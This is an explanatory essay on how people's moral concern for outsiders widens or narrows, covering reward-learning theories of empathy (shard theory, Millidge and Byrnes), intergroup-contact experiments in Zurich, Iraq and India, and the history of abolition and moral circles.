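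Words for feelings became less common in these passages before July 1941, which Landry and colleagues treat as the start of the Holocaust. Such words became more common in other passages from the same propaganda, so the decline was not a general change in style. We would expect this pattern if propagandists were weakening their readers' sympathy before the mass killing began.

After July 1941, words for thought and intention, such as "plans", "evil" and "sadistic", became more common in the passages about Jews. Landry and colleagues think the propagandists may have begun to portray Jews as demons who were highly capable but morally subhuman. But these words increased by almost the same amount at that date in the passages that were not about Jews. Afterward, they tended to keep rising in the passages about Jews and to fall in the others.

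The material is also limited. Four-fifths of the months before the Holocaust had too little text to analyse, and one person selected all the passages. Even a complete archive would show only how propagandists wrote, not what their readers believed or why anyone killed.

### Three routes to harm

People can harm outsiders because they don't think about them, because they give them little weight, or because they want them to suffer. Suppose that a factory owner can save 2 by dumping waste in a river, which costs people downstream 10. In the earlier formula, dumping changes u by 2 − 10γ, provided that he takes those people into account:

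| Route | γ | Change in u if he considers them | Does he dump the waste? | Would he still dump it if it saved him nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 0.5 | 2 − 5 = −3 | Yes, because he counts only the 2 | He has no reason to |
| Low weight | 0.1 | 2 − 1 = +1 | Yes | No (−1) |
| Hostility | −0.1 | 2 + 1 = +3 | Yes | Yes (+1) |

All three owners pollute the river, but they respond differently to the same remedy. A photograph of the people downstream would stop the inattentive owner. The owner who gives those people little weight already knows about them, but would stop if the fine for dumping were more than 1. The photograph might please the hostile owner, who would stop only if the fine were more than 3.

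Harris and Fiske's account and Cameron's card decks are mainly about attention, while the reward responses of rival fans look more like hostility. Denying that others can feel is harder to classify. If the first owner considered the people downstream but believed they would lose only 2, he would calculate 2 − 0.5 × 2 = +1 and dump the waste. He would behave like someone who cares little, but his mistake would be underestimating how much they suffer, much as some of the Colombian villagers misjudged who was poor.

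Correcting such a mistake should reduce harm done for gain. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind*, a 2023 experiment, tentatively supports this. People who came to see animals as more capable of feeling were less willing to harm them for human purposes, but the experiment's overall effect was so uncertain that there may have been none.

Hostility can also rest on mistakes, usually about what outsiders intend or have done. Over warns that asking people to reflect on a hated group's humanity could backfire if it leads them to think more about the group's supposed malice. When people want to punish outsiders for something the outsiders did not do, evidence of innocence may protect those outsiders better than reminders that they can suffer.

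## How learning from reward could widen or narrow concern

A stranger's pain does no damage to the person watching, so it is not obvious why watching should be unpleasant. A brain rewarded only for its own food, warmth and safety might learn to take an interest in other people only when they were useful. Researchers disagree about whether sympathy arises from the way brains learn or needs a separate innate drive. The answer affects how far sympathy is likely to extend.

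### Shard theory

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, starts from a limit on what genes can do. A brain learns most of its concepts after birth, and no two brains store them in quite the same place. The genome can't specify which neurons will represent death, so it can't contain an instruction such as "feel bad when thinking about death". But it can specify a general way of learning and some crude circuits that produce reward, for example when sugar touches the tongue.

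If the sugar in juice pouches repeatedly triggers reward, a small child learns to seek juice whenever they see or think of a pouch. Pope and Turner call this kind of context-dependent influence on decisions a shard. An adult has many shards, each favouring the kind of plan that led to reward in the past, and together they make up the person's values.

Kindness would then be a set of habits too. The same rewards, such as the friend's smile in the earlier example, could teach someone to care about everybody or only about friends, so shard theory is compatible with both broad and narrow concern.

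Critics pointed out that many attitudes, including political ones, are partly heritable, which seems to suggest that genes specify more than crude rewards. Turner replied that genes can affect how well or how readily parts of the brain learn without specifying what they learn.

Pope and Turner think people are valuable evidence about how to train AI. Humans are the only known general intelligences that have come to care about human beings, so some process must produce this concern, even if nobody fully understands it. Researchers don't need to repeat the evolution that created this process, just as aircraft designers didn't need to repeat the evolution of birds.

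Others replied that people treat one another well largely because they have similar amounts of power. Most people do far less for animals, they said, and someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent might care about nobody. Defenders of the approach pointed to vegans, who care about creatures that could never repay them, and argued that developers would need to reproduce only the process that creates such people, rather than the average result for humanity. Vegans show that concern for the powerless is possible, but their example is of little practical use until somebody knows why they care about animals when most people eat them.

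Human development is also better evidence about an AI system that learned as the brain does than about today's language models. The behaviour of such a system would come from reward. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that a language model instead produces a given output mainly because people would write something similar in the same circumstances, though he expects reward to have a growing influence on language models too.

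### Does empathy arise by default?

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special drive. In his account, the brain's learned reward model assigns value to new situations based on their resemblance to familiar ones. Brains also use many of the same concepts for themselves and for others, because separate concepts of "pain when I feel it" and "pain when she feels it" would take twice the space and twice the experience to learn. The thought of another person in pain therefore resembles the thought of being in pain oneself, and a reward model that has learned to assign a low value to one will tend to do the same for the other.

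Empathy should then weaken gradually as others become less similar. Millidge thinks this fits evidence that people empathise more with their in-group than with outsiders, and more with closely related species than with distant ones. He also thinks evolution has often reduced this empathy, for instance towards rivals. An AI system might acquire empathy for humans in the same way if it represented their experiences much as it represented its own. Training on human writing could make this more likely, while having no body and running in a data centre could make it less likely.

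Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that this kind of spillover should not last. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta because the two look alike, but only until the first bite. The child's brain has to distinguish the two foods to predict what will happen when the child eats them, and it can then learn a separate value for each.

Eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are just as easy to tell apart. A woman who eats tofu enjoys the taste and becomes less hungry, but she gets neither effect from watching her friend eat it. If her reward model predicts pleasure from watching, the absence of that pleasure corrects the model. Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but he thinks this feeling would soon disappear unless some evolved mechanism preserved it.

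He does not deny that people work out what others feel partly by imagining themselves in the same position. But that ability can serve any motive, including a torturer's wish to hurt his victim more.

### A worked example

A toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates the dispute, though real brains are far more complicated. Suppose a baby's reward model uses two features, "someone is hugged" and "it is me", and predicts reward by adding up the weights of the features present. Both weights start at 0. After each hug, the model takes the actual reward minus the predicted reward and adds half of that difference to the weight of each feature present.

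The baby's first hug produces a reward of 1. The prediction was 0, so both weights rise to 0.5. The model now correctly predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the baby's own hugs, so further hugs don't change the weights. But it also predicts 0.5 when the baby's sister gets a hug, because "someone is hugged" is still present. This is the spillover Millidge describes.

When the sister does get a hug, the baby receives no reward. The prediction was too high by 0.5, so the weight of "someone is hugged" falls by 0.25. If the two children then take turns, the model changes as follows:

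| Stage | Weight of "someone is hugged" | Weight of "it is me" | Value of own hug | Value of sister's hug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After only the baby's own hugs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the sister's first hug | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After the baby's next hug | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 |
| After ten hugs each in turn | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.03 |
| In the long run | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same calculation works for groups. Suppose an older child receives a reward of 1 each time she helps a member of her in-group, perhaps from praise or from an innate drive. The features are now "someone is helped" and "they are in my group". Before she meets any outsiders, both weights are 0.5, so she expects a reward of 0.5 from helping one. If she then helps both insiders and outsiders, the outcome depends on the actual reward for helping outsiders:

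| Reward for helping outsiders | Weight of "someone is helped" | Weight of "they are in my group" | Value of helping an outsider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She never meets any | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Parochial, with some concern for outsiders |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Universalist |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Parochial, with neglect of outsiders |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | Parochial, with hostility to outsiders |

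Meeting outsiders can therefore widen or narrow her concern, depending on what the reward function rewards. If she stops learning before she meets them, she keeps her initial estimate of 0.5, whatever the true reward would have been.

She might also avoid the experience that would correct her. If helping anyone carries a penalty of 0.7, she will help insiders, whom she values at 1, but not outsiders, whom she values at 0.5. She will then never discover that helping outsiders would also have produced a reward of 1. People sometimes avoid such discoveries on purpose. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes says that he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. A member of a feuding family might similarly avoid the other side for fear of coming to like them.

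The initial figure of 0.5 depends on how the learner represents the world. With ten equally weighted features, helping an outsider would start at 0.9 if insiders and outsiders shared nine of them, but at 0.1 if they shared only one. This matches Millidge's prediction that empathy depends on similarity. However, the initial figure does not affect the final values in the table if learning continues.

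Millidge accepts that strong enough learning could remove the spillover. He suggests that the brain may use the spillover as a signal and then supply real reward, for instance by checking whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. In the toy calculation, this would make the reward for the sister's hug positive instead of 0. Byrnes agrees that something like this could work, but says that a specific evolved mechanism would then be responsible for empathy, and researchers would need to find out what it is.

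A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that the environment could supply the reward instead. A young social animal does better when those around it do well, so it may learn to value their welfare without any special circuit. Byrnes doubted that this lesson would last once the animal no longer depended on others. He gave the example of driving, which he was not allowed to do as a child but started without a second thought once he was old enough. The reader answered that being nice is still rewarded in almost every environment. That could explain a lot of everyday kindness, but not kindness to people who have nothing to offer in return.

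### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes's own view is that the brain's reward function responds directly to how other people seem to feel. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a mechanism with four steps:

1. Innate circuits detect simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking.
2. The brain learns what goes with these signs, so that just thinking about someone can trigger the same response.
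3. This response briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. If the brain represents a feeling such as pain at that moment, innate circuits treat it as the other person's.
4. Those circuits produce reward or punishment, depending on what the other person seems to feel, whether they seem to be a friend or an enemy, and how important they seem.

The third step relies on the overlap Millidge describes, because the brain uses what it has learned from its own feelings to recognise other people's. The fourth step keeps that overlap from fading, because other people's feelings now lead to real reward.

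A simple formula can stand in for the fourth step:

R = f × m × p

R is the reward, f is the friend-or-enemy setting (positive for friends and negative for enemies), m is the person's importance and p is how good or bad they seem to feel. Byrnes gives no numbers, but suppose that someone is in pain, so p = −1. For a close friend (f = 1, m = 1), R = −1, a punishment. For a slightly likeable stranger (f = 0.5, m = 0.1), R is only −0.05. For an important enemy (f = −1, m = 1), R = +1, so the enemy's pain is rewarding.

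Importance and friendship are separate. For example, someone may feel equally friendly towards her neighbour and her boss but react more strongly to her boss's moods, because more depends on them.

Byrnes is unsure how the brain decides who is a friend. He thinks people probably come to seem like friends when good things happen around them, or when they resemble others who have made life better. This could produce parochialism without any innate idea of an in-group. A child whose family and friends all speak one language might feel friendlier towards other people who speak it.

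The setting can also change quickly when attention shifts. Byrnes thinks a person can feel hostile to Genghis Khan when remembering his massacres and friendly a second later when admiring his leadership. A similar change might explain why Manchester United supporters helped a Liverpool fan after thinking about football fans in general.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the resulting rewards into four types:

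| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

He thinks one circuit could produce both sympathy and the desire for approval. People react especially strongly to others at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about them. So they learn to want that person to feel good in general, and also to feel good about them in particular.

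Much of this is conjecture. Byrnes is very confident that the brain has separate learning and innate parts, and that people have innate detectors for other people that thoughts can come to trigger through learning. He feels fairly good about the role he gives to attention. He describes the circuit for compassion and spite as speculative and oversimplified at best, and he can only guess where its neurons are. The 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the theory as a sketch.

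In experiments, rats will free a trapped rat only if they feel friendly towards it, which gives some indirect support to the idea of a friend-or-enemy setting. Byrnes notes that rats might help for a simpler reason, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a happy rat.

The theory is also hard to test. One reader suggested measuring whether stage fright increases as people look at more faces in the audience. Byrnes replied that he could easily explain the opposite result, since frightened people might avoid looking. His theory fits much of everyday experience, but that is weak evidence if it would fit many other patterns equally well.

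### Caring about people who are absent

If sympathy depends on detecting faces and voices, it is puzzling that people care about anyone they can't see or hear. Byrnes's explanation depends on whether generalization happens before or after the reward signal, a distinction he illustrates with the example of a spider.

Innate circuits can detect a spider in plain view but not one hidden behind a sofa. If only the visible spider triggers punishment, a woman may still dread the hidden one at first, because her learned reward model treats the two situations as similar. This generalization after the reward signal doesn't last. The punishment stops whenever she closes her eyes, so she gradually learns that spiders she can't see are nothing to worry about.

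Now suppose that the thought of a hidden spider can also trigger the innate circuit, which would be generalization before the reward signal. The thought then leads to real punishment, so further learning maintains her dread.

Sympathy could persist in the same way. In the hug calculation, the value of the sister's hug fell to 0 because the hug produced no reward, but a distant friend's happiness keeps its value if the thought of it triggers Sympathy Reward. The response may still be weaker than it would be face to face. Byrnes suggests that a news report of an earthquake on the other side of the world is only indirectly connected to the faces and voices that trigger the circuit most strongly.

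This still doesn't explain why the brain continues to respond to thoughts of people when no one is there. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes proposes that the brain updates this response only when people are present, so the learned response persists in their absence.

Byrnes illustrates the result with an imaginary offer. An all-powerful being will give his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. He will never meet the aliens, and nobody will find out. He would refuse because thinking about what happened to them would be unpleasant.

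He later decided he had overemphasized the pause in learning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which also considers how an AI system might acquire the wrong moral circle, he writes that such pauses alone lead to things like phobias and excessive caution. Kindness requires a reward function that responds to the right thing, in this example the belief that the aliens are happy. The calculation for insiders and outsiders supports this, since a learner that stops learning keeps its initial estimate, whether or not that estimate is kind.

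A reader objected that for most of history people lived alongside slaves with little concern for their suffering, and argued that broad compassion came more from culture and reasoning than from instinct. Byrnes replied that indifference needs no special explanation, because people are indifferent to many things, such as whether a tree has an odd number of leaves. He was trying to explain how compassion is possible, and made no claim about how common it is.

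That is a fair reply, but the theory still has trouble explaining slavery. Slave owners often saw their slaves' faces and heard their voices every day. If the innate circuits work as Byrnes proposes, something must have stopped them from producing much sympathy.

### Why sympathy fails

*Social drives 1* lists five ways this can happen. Several resemble processes that researchers have studied under the name of dehumanization. The last column shows how each would affect the formula R = f × m × p:

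| Cause | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Not thinking about the person | Turning off the news | The circuit does not respond |
| Not instinctively seeing them as a person | Noticing only their deformities | The circuit does not respond |
| Seeing them as an enemy | Enjoying a rival's injury | f becomes negative |
| Seeing them as unimportant | Barely reacting to a servant's distress | m is close to 0 |
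| Thinking they are doing well | Believing that slaves are content | p is too high |

People also have a motive to avoid feeling sympathy. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so reward reinforces anything that stops the discomfort. Helping can stop it, but looking away is often easier. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, doesn't matter or is really fine.

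Suppose the reward is −2 for watching a stranger suffer, −3 for helping, and 0 for looking away. Looking away is the most attractive choice, and stronger sympathy doesn't change this. If sympathy lowers the reward for watching to −4, helping becomes more rewarding than watching, but looking away still has the highest reward.

Byrnes therefore thinks the harder question is why people ever pay attention to suffering. He suggests that anxiety can force them to notice it, and that love and an interest in other people also play a part. Another reason is Approval Reward, because people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion. If helping the stranger brings 2 units of pride and looking away brings 2 units of shame, helping is worth −3 + 2 = −1 and looking away is worth −2, so the person now helps.

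The desire for approval can also change whom people care about. Byrnes gives the example of someone who thinks of bees as little machines but starts to care about them because her friends do. However, some people take pride in being vicious, and approval can encourage that too. In the example of the child who meets outsiders, her own group's approval could raise the reward for helping them from 0 to 1, or its disapproval could lower the reward to −1.

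Someone who learns to be kind because it wins approval may come to care about outsiders themselves or only about being admired. Observing how they act in secret might not reveal which, because people often imagine how they would look to others even when alone. A better test would be whether they stay kind to outsiders after their friends start admiring something else.

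## Whether kindness learned with some people extends to others

In the toy calculation, meeting outsiders could widen or narrow a child's concern. Researchers have tested versions of this in people by arranging for someone to have good experiences with particular partners, then measuring how that person treats others who weren't involved. How much kindness carries over depends on who those others are. A new player in the same football league is much more like the original partners than a stranger in a city people are afraid to visit.

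### Help from one outsider

Hein, Engelmann and colleagues (2016) recruited 40 men in Zurich for *How learning shapes the empathic brain*. Each participant lay in a scanner and watched a man of Swiss descent and a man of Balkan descent receive painful shocks. People of Balkan descent are a large minority in Switzerland, and their presence is often portrayed as a problem. The participants' left anterior insula responded more strongly to the Swiss man's pain, as it had to the pain of fellow supporters in the football study.

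The participant then faced shocks himself. In each of 20 rounds, another man could give up five francs to spare him, and he did so in 15 of them. This helper had a typical Balkan name for half the participants and a Swiss name for the rest. Afterwards, each participant watched two new men, again one from each group, receive shocks.

After the Balkan man had helped them, participants responded more strongly to the pain of a different Balkan man. Participants who received help equally often from a Swiss man showed no detectable change. Empathy for outsiders therefore increased only when the help came from an outsider.

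Hein and colleagues attribute this to surprise. In their model, each round changes the participant's opinion of the helper by 0.3 × (outcome − expectation), on a scale where help counts as 54 and refusal as 6. After the first act of help, a man who expected 24 would raise his opinion by 0.3 × 30 = 9, while a man who already expected 44 would raise it by only 3. Participants whose brains showed a stronger surprise signal also showed a larger increase in their response to the new Balkan man.

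The first one or two kind acts seemed to matter most. Hein and colleagues report that the surprise signal in the first five rounds explained 62.5% of the variation in the later change, but this looks like a mistake. Their standardized coefficient is 0.63, and with a single predictor the share explained is the square of that, or about 40%. The estimate comes from only 20 men, and the researchers caution against relying on the exact number of kind acts needed.

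The experiment also measured the change only in brain activity. It didn't test whether participants would help the second Balkan man, or whether the change lasted beyond the session. Participants had received kindness rather than given it, so the result doesn't show that practising kindness on one outsider makes people kinder to the next.

Research on how people learn to benefit others doesn't fill that gap. *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (2016) found that more empathic people learned faster when their choices earned rewards for someone else. The study measured how quickly people learned to help one person, so we can infer little from it about whom they would help next. People can also learn empathy by watching others. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, participants' empathy for someone in pain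 changed after they had watched other people react with a lot of empathy or very little. A child might learn warmth or coldness towards outsiders in this way without ever meeting one.

### Habits of cooperation

Economists have studied this question by looking at habits. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) ran sessions with a total of 96 people and randomly assigned each session to one of two environments. In both, people played repeated prisoner's dilemma games with changing partners. In the cooperative environment, the chance of playing another round with the same partner was 7 in 8 after each round. In the other, it was 1 in 8, and the reward for exploiting a cooperative partner was larger.

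These rules reward cooperation in one environment and betrayal in the other. Suppose a partner cooperates until the first betrayal and never again. In the first environment, betraying him gains 1 point now but loses 3 points in every later round. With an average of 7 later rounds, the expected loss is 21 points. In the second, betrayal gains 2 points, and the expected loss is about 0.4 because an average of one-seventh of a round remains. People learned to cooperate in the first environment and to defect in the second.

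Everyone then played several anonymous one-off games, including the dictator game. People from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7% of their money, compared with 9.5% for people from the uncooperative one. Peysakhovich and Rand had adjusted the starting sums so that the cooperators did not enter these games with more money.

But the recipients had taken part in the same session, so a dictator might have judged them by the partners she had just met. Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the test online with 237 Americans and told them clearly that the recipients had not played in the earlier games. The gap remained, 27.4% versus 16.5%.

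They think the games changed people's habits rather than their calculations. The difference was clear among the 65 people in the first experiment who got at least one of three trick questions wrong, a sign of relying on intuition, but was not detectable among the 31 who got all three right. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) later found a similar pattern in only one of four comparisons, so this explanation is uncertain.

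Peysakhovich and Rand compared a good environment with a bad one and had no neutral group, so cooperation may have made people more generous or betrayal may have made them meaner. Other evidence points towards the second possibility. In a later experiment, 168 people played both long and short games, half in each order. They gave a stranger about 25% of their money beforehand and 19% afterwards, whichever games they had played last. *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* describes another experiment in which people shared and donated less when they returned to the laboratory for a second session, apparently because they had learned in the first that nobody there would thank them for generosity or scold them for meanness.

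Engl and colleagues measured people before and after, which helps to separate the two possibilities. Groups of four played two games side by side for 20 rounds. In each game, a player received 20 points per round and could put any number of them into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. The games were identical except that, in most groups, one had a rule that anyone who contributed less than a minimum lost all their income from that game for the round. Afterwards the experimenters removed the rule, and each person played once more with the same partners and then once with strangers.

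Before the 20 rounds, people in every condition had contributed about 11.5 points on average. Afterwards they contributed as follows:

| Rule in one of the two games | To former partners | To strangers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.95 | 8.65 |
| Full contribution, imposed | 10.40 | 10.30 |
| Minimum that rises over time, imposed | 10.35 | 10.09 |
| Minimum set by the lowest vote in the group | 12.03 | 11.37 |
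| All or nothing, decided by majority vote | 8.42 | 9.06 |

Compared with no rule, an imposed rule of full contribution raised contributions towards partners by 3.45 points and towards strangers by 1.65, about half as much. In the other conditions, the gain towards strangers was 28% to 54% of the gain towards partners and was statistically significant only where the lowest vote set the minimum.

The table shows that people who had lived under the imposed rule of full contribution treated strangers almost exactly as they treated partners. The gap between them and people without a rule was about half as large with strangers because people without a rule gave strangers more than they gave their partners. Those partners' contributions had dwindled over 20 rounds, and the resulting disappointment carried over only partly to strangers.

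The rules mostly prevented a decline in generosity rather than raising it much above its starting level. Concern for others also explains only part of the effect, since people who had played under an imposed rule of full contribution expected strangers to contribute more (11.7 points, against 9.8 without a rule). Expecting others to contribute can't motivate giving in a dictator game, and *From good institutions to good norms* found that people gave more in that game if they had just played a group game in which a central authority punished free riders.

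In all these experiments, participants had no reason to dislike the strangers, who were usually other students. The results show that people can keep cooperative habits when they move to new partners, but not that those habits extend to members of another group.

### Footballers in northern Iraq

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the two sides cooperate, share a goal, meet as equals and have the approval of the authorities. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined more than 500 studies and concluded that contact typically reduces prejudice, including prejudice towards members of the group whom people had not met. Most of those studies were not randomized, though, and tolerant people may seek out more contact.

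Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green applied a stricter standard in 2019. They accepted only studies that randomly assigned people to contact and measured the outcome at least a day later, and found 27. Contact also reduced prejudice on average in these studies, but substantially less for ethnic and racial prejudice than for prejudice against groups such as disabled people. Hardly any research had systematically tested which of Allport's conditions mattered.

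*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) reports one of the most demanding tests so far. The Islamic State had driven about 100,000 Christians from their homes in 2014, and many of them believed their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian teams for two-month football leagues and randomly assigned each team either three Muslim players, who had also fled the Islamic State, or additional Christian players. The leagues met Allport's conditions about as well as a real setting can.

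The measures covered people at different distances from the team, and the effects on Christian players differed accordingly:

| What Christian players could do | Whom it concerned | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Train with Muslims six months later | Mostly teammates and other local players | +49 percentage points |
| Vote for a Muslim to win a sportsmanship prize | Players on other teams in the league | +26 points |
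| Sign up for a mixed team next season | Future teammates | +13 points |
| Attend a mixed dinner | Muslim players, their families and friends | None detectable |
| Use an $8 voucher at a restaurant in Mosul | Muslim strangers | None detectable |

The prize vote is the best evidence that kindness extended beyond teammates, because players could not vote for anyone on their own team. Having three Muslim teammates evidently made Christians fairer to Muslims they had only played against. Of the mixed teams, 15% later recruited other Muslims from the league or the neighbourhood.

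Beyond football the effect seems to stop. Part of the reason may be, as Mousa points out, that voting is easy, while the restaurant was a 40-minute drive away in a city with terrible associations. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Christians with Muslim teammates were also no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours and no more willing to trust a Muslim to receive money on their behalf, even though saying so in a survey would have been easy. Their views on the general principle changed more easily than their feelings about the people it covers, since they did become more likely to agree that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary.

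The study had between 183 and 459 Christian players, depending on the measure, which was too few to rule out modest effects on strangers. However, Mousa directly compared behaviour inside and outside the league, and found that mixed teams had raised tolerance by about 30 percentage points more inside it.

The exception was players on mixed teams that reached the final, who became more tolerant of Muslim strangers. Winning without Muslim teammates made little difference. Mousa suggests that it may take an exceptionally good experience to outweigh what people learned in a war. But this was an exploratory analysis of a few teams, and players who got on unusually well may have been more likely to win.

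### Cricket teams and mixed schools in India

In Iraq, every player on a mixed team had teammates from the other group. *Types of Contact* (Lowe, 2021) tested whether being on the same side matters by randomly assigning Indian men from different castes to cricket leagues or a control group. It also randomized whether each league player's teammates came from his own caste or several, and which castes he played against. *Unity in cricket* (Lowe, 2018) reports that the experiment had over 1,000 participants.

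Men with cricket teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines, traded more efficiently in an exercise with real stakes, and favoured their own caste less. An earlier summary in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry reports that favouritism fell by 33% in votes on who should receive cricket rewards. Having opponents from other castes, by contrast, generally reduced cross-caste interaction.

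Schoolchildren in Delhi had years together, compared with two months for the Iraqi footballers. According to PEPF's *Generosity, discrimination, and diversity in Delhi private schools*, a summary of the research, the city's government required elite private schools in 2007 to reserve 20% of their places for poor pupils, who paid no fees. Schools brought in the policy at different times, so researchers could compare rich pupils who had poor classmates with similar pupils who did not.

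Rao (2019), in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, found that rich pupils with poor classmates were more generous and egalitarian. They also discriminated less against poor children and were more willing to spend time with them. These effects came from personal interaction between rich and poor pupils, not merely from attending the same school.

This is more encouraging than the result from Iraq, and Mousa cites it as an exception to the usual difficulty of extending the effects of contact to a whole group. But the two studies differ in almost every respect. The pupils were young, belonged to the privileged group, had years more contact, and had not recently fled from people they associated with their new classmates. Any of these differences could explain why their kindness spread further.

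### What makes kindness spread further

Cooperation has the best support, because the cricket leagues varied it at random while keeping the sport and the players' castes the same. Approval from the authorities and equal status have much less support, because everyone in Mousa's leagues had both and the effect still faded outside football. They are evidently not sufficient, though they may be necessary.

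It is less clear whether longer contact spreads kindness further. The Delhi schools suggest that it does, but in Zurich most of the effect came from the first couple of kind acts. Both results could hold because a few surprises might quickly correct a low opinion of a group, while friendship and the habits that go with it take longer. An experiment in India by Chakraborty, Ghosh, Lowe and Nellis (2024) supports this distinction. According to VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, it compared "broad" contact, in which people met many members of another group, with "deep" contact, in which they spent a long time with one. Broad contact corrected mistaken beliefs about the group and deep contact built social and economic ties, but neither effect extended fully to the rest of the group.

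Deep contact can fail to widen concern because the better someone knows an outsider, the easier it is to credit the good experience to that person rather than to the group. A Christian striker may come to like his Muslim goalkeeper without changing his opinion of people in Mosul. Psychologists have long suspected that the benefits of contact spread further when the outsider seems typical of the group. In 1984 David Wilder reported that a pleasant meeting with a student from a rival college improved opinions of the college when the student seemed typical of it, but not when she seemed like an exception.

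This might also help explain why the effect spread so readily in Zurich. Participants there knew almost nothing about their helper except his Balkan name, and just as little about the second man, so they could learn about little besides the group. Friendships outside the laboratory rarely begin with so little information. To test whether this difference matters, researchers would need to vary how typical of the group the outsider seems, then measure how much participants sacrifice to help strangers from the same group weeks or months later.

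## How far moral circles have widened in history

Two months of football did little to widen concern for Muslim strangers in Mosul, but over centuries concern seems able to widen much further. Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1750, but no country's law allowed it after Mauritania abolished it in 1981. Many writers have taken such changes as evidence that moral concern tends to spread outward, from the family to the nation, to humanity and eventually to animals.

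Evidence of how far moral circles have widened comes from what people say, what their laws require and what they are willing to pay. These often conflict. For example, a country can outlaw cruelty that most of its citizens still pay for, and people can fund a good cause without caring much about those it helps.

### Darwin, Lecky and Singer

The Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky, in *History of European Morals from Augustus to Charlemagne* (1869), wrote that benevolence at first covers only the family. It then spreads to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. Lecky thought that earlier people also had the idea of kindness. A Roman, a Tudor Englishman and a Victorian would all have called it a virtue, though the Roman could have enjoyed watching gladiators.

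Two years later, in *The Descent of Man*, Darwin suggested a cause. As tribes merged into larger communities, each person would see by simple reasoning that he should extend his sympathy to fellow citizens he had never met. After that, only an artificial barrier would stop it from reaching people of every nation and race. The same book contains the argument about warring tribes that Choi and Bowles later modeled, so Darwin evidently thought that sympathy could extend beyond the tribe even if it had evolved through conflict between tribes.

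The philosopher Peter Singer developed the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He accepted that altruism began with help for kin and for people who return favours, but argued that people who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another. A man who takes more than his share of food can't defend himself by saying that it benefits him, because nobody else has any reason to accept that. He needs a reason that would hold for anyone in his position, which means treating his own interests as no more important than those of others in the group.

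Singer thought the same reasoning applies between groups, because an outsider is no more convinced by "it is for us" than a neighbour is by "it is for me". He saw no good reason to stop widening moral concern before it included every creature that can suffer. He compared reasoning to an escalator because people who step onto it can't know how far it will take them.

The step from the individual to the group in this argument is open to dispute. The rule "everyone may put their own family and country first" also applies to everybody, and a person can offer it to outsiders without contradiction. Many people sincerely believe it. In January 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, argued that people should love their family first, then their neighbours, community and country, and then the rest of the world. Pope Francis replied in a letter to American bishops that Christian love does not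 spread outward in concentric circles.

*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) provides some evidence on what people think when asked to consider what is right. The researchers surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents divided a hypothetical $1,000, adjusted for local incomes, between an in-group member and a stranger. They could keep none of it and had to assume that both recipients had the same standard of living. The researchers told half the respondents to do what they thought was morally right.

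On average, people gave about 63% to the in-group member, and the moral instruction lowered this by only 0.6 percentage points. Most people who favoured their own group apparently thought they were right to do so. But a telephone question leaves little time for argument, and Singer was describing a process that could take centuries. Child development also fits his theory poorly. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, point out that younger children, who reason less well, sometimes have wider circles than older ones.

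### Slavery, war and legal equality

Abolition is the clearest case of a moral circle widening, partly because it was expensive. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign to suppress the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income each year for 60 years.

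They also concluded that religious abolitionists were mainly trying to cleanse their own society of sin and were moved less by a sense of community with all human beings. The compensation scheme fits a mixture of motives. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and paid nothing to the enslaved people.

Legal abolition did not end slavery. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021 and another 22 million were in forced marriages. These people make up a much smaller share of humanity than slaves once did, and no government openly defends their treatment.

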